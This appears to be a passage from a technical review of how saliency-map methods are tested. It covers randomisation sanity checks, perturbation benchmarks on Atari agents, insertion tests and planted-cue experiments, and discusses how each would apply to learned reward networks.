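| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Map hardly changes |
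| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the two maps above | Map hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path, multiplied by the change in the input | Signs change, outline stays |

The example closest to a reward network is in the appendix. It is a network that outputs a single number, a patient's age in months, from an X-ray. For one X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same map whether the network's weights were trained or random.

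In the label test, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation map also changed, but it still marked most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

### Maps that act like edge detectors

Guided Backpropagation maps look convincing because they are sharp and tend to follow an object's outline. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness, produces very similar pictures without using a network.

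They worked out how this can happen in a network with one layer, which slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Its gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} w_d\,a_{p+d}$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, $w_d$ is the weight at each position, and $a$ is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. Inside a flat area the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. It changes only near an edge, and this is as true of random weights as of learned ones.

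An Atari screen is mostly flat background, so an edge detector would mark just the ball, the paddles, the enemies and the score. These are the things that a player expects a reward network to use.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found similar failures in most methods that replace the gradient with a different rule, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Many of these rules pass only positive scores back through the layers, which gradually evens them out. Suppose a layer has two units, and each sends 60% of its score to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. A score that starts entirely on the left unit becomes 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.504 and 0.496 after three. A score that starts entirely on the right unit becomes 0.496 and 0.504 after three layers, so the two maps are nearly identical even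 though the layers nearest the output gave the whole score to different units.

One form of LRP gave almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph containing both animals. This fault is easy to spot in a classifier by comparing the maps for different classes, but a reward network has only one output, so there is no second map to compare.

A saliency map that looks like an edge detector's output may still depend on the network's weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that produces such maps and tests it on 100 photographs. After all the network's weights were randomised, the regions the method selected had an overlap score of only 0.042 with the original regions, where 1 means identical.

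### Blank pixels and the input multiplier

The mixed result for integrated gradients came partly from how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In a reply to an earlier workshop version of the study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero for any network. Two maps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation near 1 if the comparison ignores signs, even when they differ at every other pixel.

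When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation after randomisation fell to about 0.4. Random gradients multiplied by the input gave 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image rather than the network. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input. Omitting the multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity between the original and randomised maps of an Inception network. In a text classifier, the maps from both versions changed as soon as randomisation began. The choice of random weights may also matter. They used one standard scheme for choosing the weights and noted that another of their measures,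 which checks how well a map accounts for changes in the output, depends on the scheme.

Occlusion maps of Atari frames have the same problem, since flat patches score zero for any network. If 80% of the locations in a frame are flat, two otherwise unrelated maps will have a rank correlation of about 0.98, and a sound method will seem to fail the randomisation test.

### Pictures with only one object

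Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome also depends on the task. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a trained network should depend on it and a random network responds to it too. Similar maps may then be correct for both networks.

Some tasks were designed so that the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, some images of digits also contained a rectangle or a ring. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another task, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Plain backpropagation (the gradient) and Guided Backpropagation both passed the randomisation test on these tasks, because they marked the relevant object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for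 a random one.

This is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation can reflect learned weights in some tasks, but it doesn't cancel the earlier failures. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on readers comparing example maps by eye, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) ran the weight test on three networks that locate objects in photographs. The researchers examined maps of 15 detections by eye and scored each combination of map method and network by how much the map changed. All four methods scored 7 on one network and 5 on another. On the third, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5. The network on which every method scored 7 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation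 has nothing to set to zero and works like the plain gradient. A pass on Inception v3 is therefore weak evidence about the small networks that researchers train to predict Atari rewards.

### Why a larger change isn't always better

Ranking methods by how much their maps change is unreliable, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because new noise doesn't resemble old noise. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, which helps them score well in the test.

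Their other objection is that the test randomises layers from the output backwards, so the early layers stay unchanged for most of it. Suppose an early layer has two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other. After the next layer's weights are randomised, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of adding more to a unit's output than the other group. The same parts of the image therefore remain influential, and a faithful map should keep marking them. Many large networks also have connections that skip layers and carry information around the randomised part.

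Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly in the weight test, beats the plain gradient when the test changes the image instead. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that the map scored highest and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backpropagation marks edges, which blurring alters most, so part of its advantage may come from the blur. Still, the two tests disagree too strongly for either to be the only basis for choosing a method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight test only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all.

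### Repairs and recent use

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) offers two revised versions of the randomisation test. One averages the maps of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures the relative increase in the map's entropy. Entropy is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. The second version ranks Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order.

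The revisions help only moderately. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across settings, and the new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. A map of random numbers sometimes outranked real methods. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed at least slightly, so the test rules out very little if any change counts as a pass.

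Papers from 2026 still use the weight test, mostly as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the weight test as a complementary diagnostic. It reports that after a classifier's last three layers were randomised, one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, which means the method clearly failed the test.

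Whether a map appears to change can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomisation, but the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of regions overlapped with the original top tenth no more than expected by chance. The scores were all positive and varied smoothly, so cosine similarity was high almost regardless of where the peaks lay.

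*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) tests a network that outputs a steering value, which, like a reward, is a number. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell from 1.00 to 0.44 partway through randomisation and was 0.56 at full randomisation. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to the layout of the image. For two other outputs, the randomised maps became almost constant, which left the correlation undefined.

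### What a pass means

Passing the randomisation test shows that a saliency map depends on the network's weights, but the map can still be wrong. For example, suppose a faulty method swaps the scores of the two inputs to the function $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$. Its map is $(0.1, 3)$, which wrongly marks $x_2$ as the more important input. The method still passes because its map changes whenever the weights do.

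A map can change when the weights are randomised, and so pass this test, even if it is noisy or consistently marks the wrong regions. People sometimes still take a pass as evidence that the map is correct. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees".

### Running the tests on a reward network

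Michaud and colleagues write that gradient maps often "pass basic sanity checks", citing the 2018 study. That result comes from classifiers, and they report no such test on their own reward networks. The 2018 study also didn't cover the sliding blur they used for Atari, though a later comparison on Atari agents helps to fill that gap.

The weight test would be cheap. The T-REX network has six layers of weights, so randomising it in stages produces six altered networks beside the original. With 256 blurred images per frame, occlusion maps of 100 frames from all seven would take about 180,000 evaluations of a small network. The procedure might be:

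1. Choose frames with high, low and ordinary predicted rewards, and map them with the trained network. Record the signed change in reward at each location, not its square.
2. Randomise the layers from the output backwards and, separately, from the input forwards. Repeat with several sets of random weights.
3. Check that the predicted rewards have changed and still vary between frames. If they hardly vary, the map may be almost blank.
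4. Compare the maps only at locations where the blur altered the frame.
5. Compare the maps of two independently randomised networks with each other. Their similarity shows how much the picture's layout contributes.

A more specific check is possible in the gridworld, where the CoinFlipGoal network had much larger gradients for the image after the action than for the image before it. A network with random weights should have gradients of about the same size for both, because it hasn't been trained to favour either. If it showed the same imbalance, the trained network's map would reflect the architecture or the images rather than a learned rule.

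For a network trained by regression, the label test means shuffling the rewards among the transitions and retraining. Points are rare in most games, so the network can reach a low error without using its input. If 2% of transitions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a network that always outputs 0.02 has a mean squared error of only 0.0196. Its map is blank, so it differs from the original only because the network ignores its input. Training therefore has to continue until the network reproduces most of the shuffled 1s. Padmanabhan and colleagues added random noise to the box coordinates in their label test, but this would be a weaker choice for rewards, because if the noise averages to zero, the true reward is still the best general prediction.

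With preference data, the experimenter would flip each label at random. In T-REX the timing of this step matters, because the preferred snippet never starts earlier in its game than the other one. If the experimenter shuffled the ranking of the 12 recordings and then cut snippets by the usual rule, elapsed time would still help predict the labels. In Breakout, for example, the retrained network could infer elapsed time from the missing bricks. If its map resembled the original network's map, either the map method is insensitive to the labels or the original network had also relied on elapsed time. Flipping the labels after cutting the snippets removes the time cue, so running both versions would help to separate the two explanations.

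## Five perturbation methods compared on four Atari games

The 2018 weight randomisation test did not cover the blur maps that Michaud and colleagues used for Breakout and Seaquest. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022; preprint 2021) ran the test on blur maps and four other methods that hide or distort parts of the image. They knew of no earlier work that compared perturbation methods in this way on any kind of network. They also ran an insertion test, which checks whether the pixels a map marks really affect the output.

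Huber and colleagues trained one deep Q-network (DQN) each for Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, and tested the maps on 1,000 states per game. They chose two games that DQNs play very well, Breakout and Space Invaders, and two that DQNs play badly. A DQN takes the last four frames as input and outputs a q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action. The agent takes the action with the highest q-value. None of these agents is a reward network, so a result carries over to reward networks only if the reason for it also applies to a network with one output.

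### How the methods score a pixel

In the table, $I$ is the original image, $I'$ is an altered copy, and $q$ is the q-value of the action to be explained.

| Method | What it does to the image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers a small square with one colour | $1-q(I')$ |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurs a small circle | $\frac12\lVert \mathbf{q}(I)-\mathbf{q}(I')\rVert^2$, where $\mathbf{q}$ lists the q-values of all actions |
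| SARFA | Covers or blurs a small circle | $\dfrac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$ |
| RISE | Darkens random parts of the image, many times over | $\dfrac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$ |
| LIME | Blackens random combinations of segments | Weight of the segment in a simple linear model |

The occlusion score differs from $q(I)-q(I')$ only by a constant, so it ranks pixels by how far the q-value falls when the square covers them. It keeps the sign of the change, unlike Noise Sensitivity, which is Huber and colleagues' name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.

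Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain why an agent prefers one action to the others. It turns the q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(I,a)=\frac{\exp q(I,a)}{\sum_b \exp q(I,b)}, \qquad \Delta p = P(I,a)-P(I',a)$$

$\Delta p$ is the drop in the chosen action's share. The other quantity is $K=1/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. $K$ is close to 1 if the alteration barely changes the other actions' shares relative to one another, and close to 0 if it changes them a lot. The score is low if either $\Delta p$ or $K$ is low.

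Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a chess position in which the best move traps a rook and a queen. The player's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse by about the same amount. Older methods therefore mark the player's queen. SARFA does not, because the moves' shares hardly change. Puri and colleagues also gave puzzles to 40 chess players, who solved 72% with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, and 41% with maps scored in the way Greydanus and colleagues proposed. These figures measure how useful the maps are as hints, not whether they are faithful, but they suggest that a map marking irrelevant pieces can be worse than no map.

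*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses random masks. It makes each mask from a coarse grid, leaving each cell visible with a fixed probability and darkening the rest, then enlarges and smooths the grid to fit the image. A pixel's score is roughly the network's average output over the masks that leave it visible. LIME divides the image into segments of similar colour, called superpixels, and blackens many random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model to predict the network's output based on which superpixels are still visible.

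RISE and LIME hide several regions at once, so they can detect redundant cues that ordinary occlusion misses. In the earlier example, $R=\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs equal to 1, occlusion covers one input at a time and gives both a score of 0. If each input is instead hidden independently half the time, the output is 0 only when both are hidden, so it averages 0.75. It averages 1 over the masks that leave $x_1$ visible, so RISE gives $x_1$ a score of 1, compared with 0.75 for an irrelevant pixel. LIME's linear model gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a weight of 0.5 each.

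RISE has a drawback for rewards learned from preferences, because these can contain an arbitrary constant. The constant cancels in an occlusion map, but in a RISE map it adds a slightly different amount to each pixel because the number of masks is finite. With 1,000 masks and $p=0.5$, a constant of 10 would add random variation of around 0.3 between pixels, which could hide a real effect of 0.1.

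### A blur map that hardly depends on the output layer

Huber and colleagues randomised the network in stages from the output layer backwards, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. They counted a map as unchanged if only its sign changed.

Most of the methods passed the randomisation test. LIME's maps kept the same edges after randomisation, most likely because superpixel borders come from the image and don't depend on the network. LIME did well on the other two similarity measures.

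Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. That layer turns the network's internal activity into q-values, so a faithful map should depend on it heavily. The fault was in the formula for the score, not in the blur. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but the maps depended far more on the output layer when Huber and colleagues replaced the score with the one from Occlusion Sensitivity, which is based only on the chosen action.

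They suggest that a score summed over all actions picks up a general disturbance in the outputs instead of a specific change. They don't derive this, but a short calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how it could happen. Let $\delta$ be the change in the activity of the last hidden layer when the program blurs one location, and let $W$ be the weights of the output layer, with one row per action. The changes in the q-values are then $W\delta$, and the score is

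$$S=\tfrac12\lVert W\delta\rVert^2$$

Now replace $W$ with independent random weights that have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. For $m$ actions, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\tfrac12\,m\,\sigma^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

If the weights are normally distributed, the score typically deviates from this average by a fraction $\sqrt{2/m}$ of it, which shrinks as the number of actions $m$ grows. With many actions, the score is therefore close to a fixed multiple of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, the squared size of the disturbance in the hidden layer. This depends on the image and the earlier layers but not on $W$, so different sets of random weights give nearly the same map, apart from overall brightness.

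The trained network's map will also look similar if the rows of its $W$ point in many different directions. If the rows are nearly identical, all the q-values rise and fall together, and the network behaves more like one with a single output.

A reward network has only one output, so $W$ is a single row $w$ and the score is $\frac12(w\cdot\delta)^2$. This depends on the direction of $\delta$ as well as its size, and a disturbance at right angles to $w$ scores zero however large it is. The flaw does not necessarily carry over to reward networks, but squaring the change preserves some of it. Suppose that blurring location A disturbs the hidden layer twice as much as blurring location B, and that the two disturbances are at right angles. The table shows how often random normal weights would give B the higher score. A result of 50% would mean that the size of the disturbance has no effect on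 which location scores higher.

| Score | How often B outranks A |
|---|---|
| 18 outputs (the most an Atari game needs), squared changes added up | 0.3% |
| 4 outputs, squared changes added up | 10% |
| 1 output, change squared | 30% |
| 1 output, sign of the change kept | 50% |

A squared blur map of a reward network should therefore depend on the output layer much more than a blur map of an 18-action agent does, but less than a map that keeps the sign of the change. The absolute change, which Brown and colleagues used for T-REX, ranks locations the same way as the squared change, so it has the same weakness. In their repair, Huber and colleagues switched to one action and dropped the squaring at the same time, so their experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

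As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test for blur maps of a reward network, or of the single value estimate that Greydanus and colleagues also mapped. The nearest evidence comes from two reward models for text, where *reward-lens* found that splitting the score linearly among the network's components did not predict which components mattered when altered. The method and test were different, but the result is a reason not to assume that a single output makes a network easy to explain.

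### Restoring the image piece by piece

A saliency map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion test. They adapted it from Petsiuk and colleagues, who also proposed a deletion test that removes the most salient pixels first.

1. Hide the whole image.
2. Restore the 84 pixels with the highest saliency, about 1.2% of the image.
3. Feed the partly restored image to the network and record its output.
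4. Restore the next 84 pixels, and continue until the image is complete.
5. Plot the output against the share of the image restored, and take the area under the curve.

If the map marks the right pixels, the output should rise early and the area should be large. Huber and colleagues ran the same test with random maps for comparison. They left out deletion because it is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps.

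They hid the image in two ways, with black and with random noise. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so it more or less deletes the objects. They divided each q-value by the q-value for the original image, so every curve ends at 1. A curve that climbed steadily from 0 to 1 would have an area of 0.5 under it. The table gives the average areas for Frostbite.

| Map | Image hidden in black | Image hidden by noise |
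|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black squares | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey squares | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| SARFA, black circles | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| LIME, best of three versions | 5.12 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Occlusion maps made with black squares did about eleven times as well as random maps when the test used black, but worse than random maps when it used noise. Maps made with grey squares did far better than random maps when the test used noise, but no better when it used black.

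The likely reason is the dark background. Covering a dark area with a black square changes little, so a black occlusion map gives that area a low score. In the noise test, however, restoring a dark area replaces bright static with black, which is a large change. A grey square also changes the dark area, and the noise is mid-grey on average. The test therefore favours maps made with a replacement similar to the noise that hides the image.

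An area of 5.65 is odd in itself, because it means the partly restored images received, on average, more than five times the q-value of the real frame. Some of this may be reasonable, since an occlusion map that keeps the sign ranks helpful objects first and dangerous ones last, so for much of the test the screen shows opportunities and few threats. But the network never trained on a black screen with a few scattered patches of the game, and nothing in its training kept its output on such an image within sensible limits.

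Huber and colleagues also found that when noise hid the whole image, some agents gave it a higher value than the original and others gave it a strongly negative one. In Space Invaders with noise, the average area under the curve was negative for random maps and for all the methods in their main comparison, although every curve ends at 1. Much of the area under such a curve comes from the network's reaction to noise, which is weak evidence of how it uses real frames.

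Noise Sensitivity scored close to random in both Frostbite tests. This seems to count against the blur maps used on reward networks, though squaring probably explains part of the low score. Squaring removes the signs from a map, so the test restores a dangerous enemy as early as a useful object, and the map can't produce the high early values that signed maps do. In the black test, Noise Sensitivity beat random maps in all four games, though by small margins in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

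*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for the first few steps, while insertion starts from an artificial one. It adds that insertion gives higher scores to spread-out maps, which helps to explain RISE's good insertion results. Petsiuk and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with plain backgrounds, where a classifier may mistake the first region restored for a balloon if it is oval. They started insertion from a blurred image instead, to avoid adding sharp edges.

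### Settings matter as much as methods

Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states. For each method, they kept the best combination that took no more than about three seconds per map. They judged the settings by a combined insertion score, which is higher for better maps. For black occlusion squares, the score was 6.76 with squares one pixel wide, 2.33 with two pixels and −0.06 with four. The one-pixel version took 11 seconds per map, so they used two pixels.

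This tuning gives each method a fair chance, but it also fits the methods to the insertion test before the final comparison. Huber and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, adjusting the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, is worse because it may produce convincing maps that don't match what the network does. Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues reported an insertion test of the settings they used on their reward networks.

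### The value of a state and the choice of an action

A q-value mixes two kinds of information, namely how good the situation is and how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Huber and colleagues separate them with the advantage, which is the q-value minus the average over all actions $\mathcal{A}$:

$$A(I,a)=q(I,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}q(I,b)$$

If three actions have q-values of 50, 48 and 46, the first has an advantage of 2. Nearly all of its q-value comes from the state, and only the 2 affects which action is chosen. Huber and colleagues therefore ran the insertion test on the q-value, as a measure of state value, and separately on the advantage. The results below are from tests that used black to hide the image.

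| Game | q-value: Occlusion | q-value: SARFA | q-value: random | Advantage: Occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In every game, occlusion scored higher than SARFA on the q-value and lower on the advantage, but neither was always the best method. Versions of LIME scored highest on both measures in Breakout, with 7.48 on the q-value and 0.71 on the advantage, and LIME narrowly led on the q-value in Space Invaders. RISE came closest to working across all the tests, but it did considerably worse than a method matched to the particular test.

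A reward network resembles the state-value case because its single output scores a transition and doesn't rank actions. The average over outputs is therefore the output itself, and the advantage is always zero. SARFA fails for the same reason, since the share $P$ of a single output is always 1, so $\Delta p$ is always 0 and the map is blank. (If the reward network takes the action as an input, one could compare the rewards for each action, but SARFA would then explain the preference between actions and not the reward itself.) The benchmark results therefore support using occlusion, RISE or LIME for a reward network, and the benchmark's favourable assessment of SARFA doesn't apply.

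The split also explains a striking difference between the Pac-Man maps. Every method except SARFA frequently marked the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. They point out that the score is a good indicator of the value of the state but that a player doesn't need it to choose a move. If covering the score lowers every q-value by 5, the occlusion score changes by 5. The shares do not change at all:

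$$\frac{\exp(q_a-5)}{\sum_b\exp(q_b-5)}=\frac{\exp q_a}{\sum_b\exp q_b}$$

Leaving the score out, as SARFA does, makes sense when explaining why Pac-Man turned left, but a map of a reward network should reveal cues like the score, as it did in Seaquest. A DQN and a reward network probably use the score differently. A DQN can estimate future reward from the score itself, while the Seaquest reward network only needed to detect that the score had changed.

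### Why the tests themselves are unreliable

Huber and colleagues used several versions of the insertion test because earlier work had warned against relying on just one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined tests of this kind on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network.

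The edge detector did poorly in the test that removes the most salient pixels first. Removing the least salient pixels first should produce the same ranking, but it reversed the order of the methods and put the edge detector among the best. This is apparently because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Using random colours instead of the average colour also changed which method came first in the test that removes the most salient pixels first.

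They then checked whether the tests ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. On their scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The best result was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had raised the agreement. A method with a good average can therefore be a poor choice for a particular frame. The Atari results also vary widely between frames. In Breakout, LIME's average of 7.48 has a standard deviation of 9.6.

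Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and say that the problems they found can occur but won't always. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found similar problems in medical imaging, using deletion tests on a network that looks for tumours in breast scans. In these tests, a lower score means that removing the marked regions reduced the network's confidence faster.

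When the covered regions were filled with a black far darker than anything in the scans, removing regions in random order scored 0.355 and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the methods seemed useless. When the fill was the darkest value in each scan, random order scored 0.476 and the best method 0.323. The extreme black probably disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which regions it covered. The network was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks, but the choice of fill clearly affected the scores.

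Poolpol and colleagues prefer a third option, which drops the chosen regions from the network's computation instead of painting over them. This works for transformers, which process an image as separate patches, but not for the convolutional networks in the Atari reward experiments, because these networks need a value for every pixel.

### Adapting the insertion test to rewards

The insertion test would need changes before anyone could use it on a reward network. Dividing by the output for the original image works for q-values well above zero, but most transitions in a game earn no reward. If the network outputs 0.01 for an ordinary frame, the division multiplies every fluctuation by 100. It would be better to leave the outputs undivided and report results for frames with and without reward separately.

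The starting image is a harder problem because the CoinFlipGoal network probably already gives a blank grid the full reward. The curve would then start at the value it is supposed to reach at the end, and even a random map could score highly.

The experimenter could avoid this by starting from a real frame with a different reward. In Breakout, they could take one stack of frames in which the ball is still approaching the wall and another from a moment later, when it hits a brick. Copying pixels from the later stack into the earlier one, most salient first, should raise the output from about 0 to about 1. Most of the screen is identical in the two stacks, so the intermediate images would look much more like real frames than patches on a black or noisy background do, although they could still contain half a ball or two balls. The experimenter should also compare the result with copying the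 pixels that differ in random order, because otherwise a map could do well just by marking whatever moved.

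## Tests with a planted cue

The insertion test is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data. If they confirm that the network uses it, they know which pixels a faithful map should mark.

The confirmation is necessary because a network may ignore a planted cue when the rest of the image is informative enough. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed that possibility in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by randomly labelling photographs of two similar bird species and altering only the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. The birds no longer helped to predict the label, so a network with accuracy well above 50% had to be using the alteration.

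A milder check is to reverse the cue during testing. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) did this with models that rate image quality, whose single output resembles a reward. Each of four planted cues made the ratings more accurate when it pointed the same way as in training. When a cue was reversed, the models did worse than controls trained with an uninformative cue.

### Hint pixels in three Atari games

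Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue for agents in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. At every step, a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen encoded the action that an expert agent rated most probable. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy. The "overfit" agents received the real hints, while the control agents received random values in the same pixels.

After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average, and the researchers could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play. The blur maps differed clearly in all three games. The overfit agents' maps marked the hint pixels, sometimes along with the ball, while the control agents' maps marked objects in the game.

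The control agents make this good evidence because they also had hint pixels on their screens, so the maps weren't just marking anything bright. The flaw in the blur method's scoring probably matters little here, because training on the hints also changed the network's earlier layers. Scrambling the hints during play would have measured how much the overfit agents relied on them, but Greydanus and colleagues don't report doing this.

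They also showed Breakout videos of one overfit and one control agent to 31 students, first without maps and then with them. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Without maps, 67.7% of the students thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball, while with maps the same share named the hint pixels. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the agents a second time, since no group watched the plain videos twice. The task was also fairly easy, because the students could compare the two agents and the cue was visible throughout.

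### When the inspector doesn't know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which someone receives a single network without knowing what might be wrong with it. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

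To test whether a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. They compared maps using structural similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are some of the results for hand X-rays.

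| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant network and an ideal map, cue in image | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cue-reliant and normal networks, no cue in image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Cue-reliant and normal networks, cue in image | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A good method would score high in the top row and low in the other two. Both methods marked the tag when it was in the image, but neither did well on the blur. In the bottom row, the map of a normal network also tended to mark the tag, so there is a risk of false alarms.

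The middle row matters most to an inspector who has no images with the cue. The two networks' gradient maps differ there (0.37), but this may not be a warning sign, because the comparison has no baseline and the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. The median with maps was still 3 when people were warned about possible spurious cues. The maps therefore made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only in the group that received the warning and used a different tool, which tests whether a network depends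 on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the cue is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective.

### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the missing baseline. They trained 12 normal networks on the same photographs with different random seeds and compared them with 24 abnormal ones. For each image, they calculated

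$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect's map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}$$

A method detected an abnormal network if its average $A$ over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every normal network.

For four of the abnormal networks, the number of the correct class was printed in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training photographs. Denain and Steinhardt also measured how often an image with the number had a higher $A$ than an image without it, where 50% is chance.

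| Method | Networks detected using images without the number | How often the image with the number had the higher $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 4 | 42–85% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 69–80% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 53–55% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 51–70% |

The cue was a small number, always in the same corner, yet three of the four methods failed to detect it in at least half of the networks. One reason is that the images used for detection didn't contain the number, but Grad-CAM stayed close to chance even on images that did. The 42% for integrated gradients comes from the network that saw the number on every training image. That network also classified ordinary photographs badly, so its maps were probably unusual with or without the number.

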